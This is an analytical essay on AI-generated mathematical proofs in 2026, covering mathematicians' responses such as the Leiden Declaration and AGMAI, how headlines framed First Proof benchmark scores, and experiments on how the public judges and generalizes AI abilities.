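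The evidence on whether AI produces such concepts changed during 2026. After First Proof's first batch, the mathematician Daniel Litt observed that people often develop useful new objects and terminology as they write a proof, while models "usually just plow ahead". But OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist. The model evidently invented a new object, but its usefulness will depend on what other people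 can do with it.

A benchmark for definitions would be hard to build. The usual sign of a good definition is that mathematicians keep using it, which takes years to find out. A quicker score would also encourage companies to generate thousands of definitions. William Thurston, a Fields medallist whom both Tao and Bessis quote, wrote in 1994 that mathematicians were not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

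### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had begun to organize before the most famous results of 2026. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), published on June 2, grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medals, endorsed it. *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI* (Tangermann) reported on the early signatories. More than 2,600 people eventually signed. Many of the declaration's recommendations concern mathematicians' own conduct, such as disclosing their use of AI and taking responsibility for the proofs they publish.

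Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", the declaration warns policymakers that technology companies have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. It tells governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases or popular reports. It also objects that publicity about individual results misleadingly presents particular mathematical tasks as measures of a product's general reasoning. Companies often assume that skill developed through theorem proving will carry over to other kinds of reasoning, but experiments with smaller models have given this only mixed support.

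A commercial incentive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. OpenAI had a strong incentive to promote the Navier–Stokes proof, and the proof was correct. In August, OpenAI exaggerated how little progress people had made on the ten problems, but the theorems were sound. Mathematicians have a stake too, since their status and funding depend partly on problem solving being difficult and rare. They are still the right people to ask what a theorem means, but they have no special expertise in whether the model that proved it can run a business.

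The declaration's warning about plausible but wrong proofs now applies less to results with a formal proof. It still applies to many others, including most of OpenAI's October results, which came without a complete Lean proof.

### Requests to stop, and Aaronson's reply

In September OpenAI asked several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members are unpaid. Martin Hairer signed the medallists' declaration and then joined the group. He called OpenAI's effort to engage with mathematicians "belated and minimal", but thought that refusing to talk would let the company portray them as out-of-touch Luddites.

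AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and sets out how they should release results if they continue. 吕 (2026) reports in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* ("Fields medallist Terence Tao criticizes OpenAI by name") that the group also asked companies not to use the results as marketing, and to disclose their prompts, computing costs and failures.

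Weinreich's essay, which argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, led to the formation of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM). After OpenAI's October release, the association declared that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026).

Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better, but considers it "totally untenable" to demand that nobody solve open problems with AI. He sees no argument that holding back would benefit the public, as opposed to some mathematicians' careers. He argues that mathematical problems have always been open to anyone, even an unpopular company, and that nobody could enforce such a rule once ordinary subscribers have models this capable. He compares the association's complaint to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa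 Ramanujan who had requested all those strange identities.

This is a good reply to the association, but it hardly applies to the medallists. They criticized the race and the way companies release results, but did not say that AI must leave open problems alone. Aaronson also agrees with them that human understanding should stay central. He expects that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they would find new uses for those ideas, some of them practical. He allows one exception, that people might be happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. The practical argument for human understanding would then be much weaker, although people would still want to understand mathematics for its own sake.

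In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher who posted his reply on a personal account, questions what counts as understanding. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but notes that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages. He expects that interpreting AI proofs will also take "a village of mathematicians". The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the people who wrote the classification could explain their own parts of it, while nobody could do that for the Riemann proof when it appeared.

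### Avigad's broader view

In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) agrees that the race to prove theorems is a problem, but mainly because it distracts from better uses of AI. He wants mathematicians to work on curated libraries of formal proofs, programs that search for objects satisfying a list of conditions, and neural networks that find patterns in mathematical data. Companies have spent billions of dollars to get language models to prove theorems, which he says is far more than anyone has spent on these other uses.

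Avigad thinks mathematicians are no more in competition with AI than drivers are with their cars. He worries more that scientists and engineers will take their problems to AI and stop looking to mathematics to understand what they are doing. He argues that mathematicians can prevent this by helping to design the new tools and by continuing to do what they have always done well, such as asking questions and building theories.

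He also offers a reassuring example from history. In 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel wrote that an abstract new textbook on his subject made him think of a pig rooting up a beautiful garden. He feared that such abstraction would destroy mathematics by the end of the century. It did not, and the abstract methods became standard. But Siegel was objecting to a book by another mathematician, who could explain and defend it, so we can't infer much from his case about proofs that come without an explanation.

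### How the companies responded

OpenAI accepted much of the advice about how to release results, but not AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on private models. It wrote in October that it was "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics" so that it could develop tools for scientists faster. Ten days later, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported a donation. The $5m was less than the tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost at public prices.

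*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture on November 23, and that OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture concerns the *permanent*, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. It holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Researchers had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. If the two systems worked independently, the second proof is useful evidence about AI, because it shows that more than one company's models can solve such a problem. It may also give mathematicians some new ideas, but it is another difficult paper for them to digest.

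### Harm to mathematics and evidence about machines

Most of the objections concern harm to mathematics, and they become more serious as the models improve. An AI system that couldn't prove anything difficult wouldn't overwhelm referees, use up the problems that students learn from, or finish a project before the people who had spent years on it. The medallists' declaration is therefore not evidence that AI is bad at mathematics. In his essay, Tao asks readers to assume that AI will become good at mathematics, and considers only what should follow.

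A solved problem is also a weaker proxy for other abilities in a machine than in a person. When a person solved a famous problem, other mathematicians could reasonably infer that the solver had found a new concept and could explain it. A correct AI proof shows that the system can find correct proofs, with whatever help it had. Showing that it can also find and explain new concepts takes separate evidence, such as a concept that mathematicians adopt or a clear explanation that the system wrote without help. The Leiden Declaration also objects to treating mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning, and that objection would hold even if the race did mathematics no harm.

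Some people dismiss these objections as moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that moving them is part of a mathematician's job, because a theorem's importance depends on how much people value it. This is a good argument for valuing theorems less once AI can prove them easily, but their lower value doesn't make the AI any less skilled.

*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) criticizes people who respond to each AI success by denying that they ever doubted it, then name a new feat that would really impress them. That criticism is fair when someone changes the standard only after a machine has met it. It doesn't apply to Bessis, who published his objection in April 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open. He imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, and predicted that mathematicians who then called the proof unintelligible would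 look like sore losers.

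## What the public concludes from these results

Most people hear about an AI result in mathematics through a headline and perhaps a few paragraphs of news, after someone has chosen which number to report and what to compare it with. First Proof's second batch, the June 2026 test of four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems, shows how much those choices matter.

### One test, several headlines

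Abouzaid and colleagues reported that seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. In Scientific American, Howlett gave the best single system, the harness ProofCouncil, a "C–" for getting six or seven problems right. In a Nature news story, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) credited ProofCouncil with six and compared it with top mathematicians.

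The organizers' published decisions also support a less flattering count, in which 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on five each, and the Princeton harness on one.

| Message | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of ten solved | Problems that at least one system solved | 70% |
| "C–" | Problems that the best system solved | 60% or 70% |
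| "Humans outperform AI" | The best system's score, against people who had already solved every problem | 60% against 100% |
| 17 of 39 passed | Every solution from every system | 44% |

The relevant score depends on what the reader wants to know. Seven out of ten is relevant to a mathematician who can pay for all four systems and recognize a correct proof. Someone who used only ChatGPT would have got five. Castelvecchi ranked the UCLA harness above ChatGPT, but the two passed equally often, and UCLA's run cost almost $4,800, compared with $117 for ChatGPT's.

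Howlett attributes the uncertainty between six and seven to answers close to the pass mark. Another reason for caution is that ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6, because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT, its main base model, solved that problem, and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on the other nine. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore think it could plausibly have solved Problem 6 too.

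American schools often give a C– for about 70%, so the grade fits seven correct answers better than six. A school grade also suggests an exam that a good student should be able to finish, but Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed Problem 6, had spent four or five months on it.

The comparison with people is the most misleading of these messages, because no mathematician took the test. Each contributor supplied a problem they had already solved, so the human score was 100% before any system started. The contributors had also worked only on their own problems, without the 24-hour limit. An expert on Möbius bands given one day for the other nine problems might well have solved none of them. Castelvecchi's headline is true only in the sense that ten groups of specialists had solved ten problems between them, while the best single system had solved six. Combined in the same way, the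 AI systems solved seven. By that standard, the third batch in October was a tie, since the systems together solved every problem.

Five days after Nature's story, Gulf News published Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. That title changed "highly rigorous" to "world's hardest" and presented a comparison as a contest with a winner. The headline on the page itself was more cautious and said that AI had failed to match top mathematicians.

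Harvard's own account, Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, had the subtitle "Humans still doing the heavy lifting". This is a claim about research as a whole, in which people asked the questions and 30 referees spent two days checking the answers. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organizers, said that AI had so far shown aptitude only for solving problems, not for posing them or building theories. He said a colleague had used AI to generate 100 research questions, of which one was really good.

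First Proof put two scores in the headline of its October press release, nine out of ten for the best system and zero for the open-weight one. The headline could also have said that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Anyone still relying on the June headlines was badly out of date by then.

The second batch also shows that the time people spend on a problem can be a poor predictor of whether AI will solve it. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken him about two weeks, at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. Greene and McCoy's problem had taken longer, but ChatGPT solved it for $11.

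### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

In *Human Learning about AI*, economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people make that kind of guess. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measured each problem's difficulty by how many people got it wrong, and then gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Its mistakes had no clear relationship to how hard people found the problems, and it did relatively badly on the ones people found easy.

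The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers as accurately as they could. Another 222 predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person. Each participant estimated the chance of a correct answer to one problem, learned whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, and then revised the estimate.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected predictions about a person. This difficulty was almost no help in predicting ChatGPT's answers. Participants also raised their estimates of ChatGPT more after it solved a hard problem, and lowered them more after it failed an easy one.

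This way of updating is sensible for people. Suppose, for example, that a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the chances are as follows.

| Result | If strong | If weak | Updated chance that the solver is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 9% |
| Solves a hard problem | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Fails a hard problem | 50% | 95% | 34% |

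A success on the hard problem is far more informative than one on the easy problem. But if a strong AI solved 90% of all problems and a weak one 60%, regardless of how hard people found them, any success would raise the estimated probability that the AI is strong from 50% to 60%. Someone who applied the first set of numbers to this AI would be much too impressed when it solved a hard problem and much too discouraged when it failed an easy one, which is an example of human projection.

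The assumption that tasks are as hard for AI as they are for people probably matters for news about AI, because nearly every famous result is a success on something people find extremely hard. A reader who makes this assumption will take such a success as strong evidence that AI can also do easier things.

### How a human-like presentation affects delegation

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects the mistake. They used two kinds of mathematics problem, marked blue and green. People succeeded 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% on green ones, while AI succeeded 66% of the time on both. The 117 participants each chose 60 times between a person and the AI, saw whether their pick succeeded each time, and earned a small bonus for each success. They then decided who should handle ten more problems of each color.

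The best choice was to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to AI. For half the participants, the AI had a name, typed out its answers like a chatbot and was the subject of active sentences. For the others, it was a "black box" without human features. Of the participants with the human-like AI, 34% gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. In the human-like AI group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

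The groups were small, and the difference between 15% and 34% was about 11 people. Dreyfuss and Raux had also picked the success rates to make this mistake as likely as possible, so 34% doesn't show how common it is in ordinary life. The mistake also made a fairly small difference to the score. At these success rates, the best choice would give an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from using AI for everything and only 10.1 from using people for everything.

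In the experiment, some people drew the wrong conclusion after watching dozens of successes and failures. News reports that describe an AI as a student with a C– or a contestant who lost to humans may have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test this.

Projection can also make people trust AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents unhelpful answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers came in pairs that other parents had rated equally useless, but one answer in each pair was a more understandable mistake. In their hypothetical example, someone asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is less baffling than advice on the best brand of baby food.

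Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust in the chatbot. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to it over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable mistakes. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. The chatbot's answers were mostly very useful, so many parents rejected a good tool because of how its mistakes looked. A screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry" may put people off in the same way.

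### Generalizing from one question to another

A reader might decide that AI is brilliant at mathematics without changing their opinion of its legal work or poetry. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far people generalize from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law, literature and business.

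When questions were paired at random, people usually didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used those pairs more often. As a result, their full set of 18,972 judgments contains many more changes of mind than a random sample would. Even in the final part of the survey, which aimed for half the pairs to change the majority's belief, only 43% did.

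These results suggest that a mathematics headline may have little effect on what people expect from AI in subjects far from mathematics. They are not conclusive, because a single exam question is much less significant than news that AI has solved a famous problem.

When people do generalize from a model's results, a more capable model can serve them worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both models might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds, they will give the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it will answer them all correctly. They will give the second model all 300, and it will answer 100 of them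 wrong.

Real models showed a similar pattern. The larger models were the better choice when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes mattered a lot, models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have chosen for them, because people had become overconfident in the larger models after a short interaction.

### When people saw ten results at once

The most recent of these experiments found much less sign of projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Each person watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. The researchers staged the failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

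Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people have no reason to bid more or less than they think the chance is worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made little difference. People bid 23 cents after seeing failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing failures on complex ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger gap. They designed the experiment to detect one of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. But answers to a secondary set of questions, about how useful people expected AI to be, did become significantly less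 favorable after failures on simple diagrams.

The bids also barely reflected how reliable the tool had been. On average, a 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents at a 90% success rate, 35 cents at 70% and 25 cents at 50%. Having to write their own instructions may have made participants more cautious, but this wouldn't obviously explain why the average bid differed by only six cents between the 90% and 50% success rates.

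These results may differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's because people saw different amounts of the AI's work. Anthis and colleagues' participants watched ten attempts arranged roughly by difficulty, followed by a summary, so they could easily notice where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with very unusual strengths and weaknesses if they can predict them. For example, people trust calculators for arithmetic even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In Dreyfuss and Raux's prediction experiment, people saw one result and had to guess the rest, which is closer to how the public learns about AI from the news.

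The models in the two earlier studies are very old. Current models would probably get almost all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems right, so someone who expected the models to fail on the harder ones would now be too pessimistic. The tendency to project may not have changed, but people now have more experience using the models.

### What surveys ask

Opinion surveys measure how people feel about AI much more often than what they think it can do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers 1,320 American adults surveyed between June 16 and July 19, most of whom had also taken part in a survey in February and March. About four in five had used or interacted with AI in the previous month. Between the two surveys, OpenAI announced its solution to the unit distance problem and First Proof published its second batch.

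There is no sign that such news reached many more people or changed their outlook. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in the first survey and 76% in the second. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. The survey could detect a change in opinion, since opposition to new local data centers rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

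Neither question was about mathematics or what AI can do. Someone may expect AI to be harmful because they think it is very capable. For example, 58% expected a negative effect on jobs. The closest question to scientific ability was one in the first survey about medical research, where 57% expected AI to have a positive effect and 16% a negative one. Of the 13 areas in the two surveys, this was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists. In this area, 72% of frequent AI users were optimistic, compared with 31% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

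The second survey ended before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Those were much bigger news, and opinions may have changed since.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts are a more direct measure of what people expect from AI. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public, but models reached 53% a year before that date.

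Almost nobody expected the progress in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but it happened in 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict the progress, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

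Some short-term forecasts were better, such as the nearly exact one for FrontierMath at the end of 2025. But in the same survey, which Epoch AI reported, the median forecast was about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on a hacking test. Part of the later rise in FrontierMath scores came from correcting the exam, which nobody could reasonably have forecast.

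The forecasts about the economy were also much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone who ignored every benchmark and assumed that life would go on much as before would have predicted the unemployment rate well, but not FrontierMath scores.

### Inflated, deflated or unmoved

Branford and Kraft (2026) make the strongest claim that benchmarks inflate the public's view of AI. In *The Benchmark Trap*, they write that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except make AI seem increasingly human-like to the public and exclude outsiders by making it seem incomprehensible. They argue that many benchmarks don't measure what they are said to measure, that journalists repeat the scores, and that the companies promoting human-like descriptions of AI profit from them. The Leiden Declaration similarly warned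 policymakers about hype.

Branford and Kraft are right about the incentives, but an incentive to mislead the public doesn't show that the public has been misled. Their claim that these benchmarks achieve nothing else is also too strong, since scores on tests such as FrontierMath reflected real improvements that most people had not expected. The projection experiments are better evidence for the claim about inflation, because they show how success on a hard problem can make people expect too much elsewhere.

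Todd's results seem to suggest the opposite, because the public expected too little progress. Headlines such as "humans won" and lists of silly AI mistakes may have contributed. But people can also underestimate progress without being influenced by skeptics. Todd attributes some of his own errors to not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and superforecasters, who study such questions carefully, missed by as much as anyone.

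The surveys fit a third possibility, that most people hardly notice either the boasts or the criticism. About a quarter of Annenberg's respondents had heard little or nothing about AI, and the spring's news apparently didn't change general attitudes. This seems the most likely description of how the general public responded to results before September 2026, though the survey questions didn't mention mathematics.

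These claims can both be true, because a person can underestimate how well AI will score and still overestimate what the score means. Someone who expected AI to take decades to solve a Millennium problem might hear that it had solved one and conclude that it must also be a reliable accountant. The first mistake is about the speed of progress, which Todd scored. The second is about how one ability carries over to others, which depends on facts about the models that headlines rarely include.

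Such a conclusion can also be correct. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* of having doubted that language models would be good at forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights. Their solutions to open mathematical problems removed that doubt. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also had direct evidence. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, and in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public tournament. Most readers have no such evidence to check their conclusions against.

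### An experiment with headlines

None of the experiments above showed people a news story about a mathematical result and then measured what they thought AI could do. Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment of this kind by randomly assigning adults to read one of five short stories. Four would describe the results of First Proof's second batch accurately but in different ways: as seven problems out of ten, as a C–, as a human victory, or with the full set of results for each system. The fifth would be about something unrelated to AI.

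Everyone would then estimate how often a particular public model succeeds at a range of tasks, from new research problems to planning a trip. The researchers would have tested the model on these tasks beforehand and would pay participants for accurate estimates. These tests are essential because a headline that raises people's estimates makes them more accurate if they started too low. Tasks outside mathematics would show how far people generalize.

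Each group would need about 400 people, or about 2,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference if individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. A further group should see the AI story among several others and choose what to read, because people in an experiment read stories they would normally scroll past. If hardly anyone in that group opened it, the wording would matter much less than the other groups' answers suggested.
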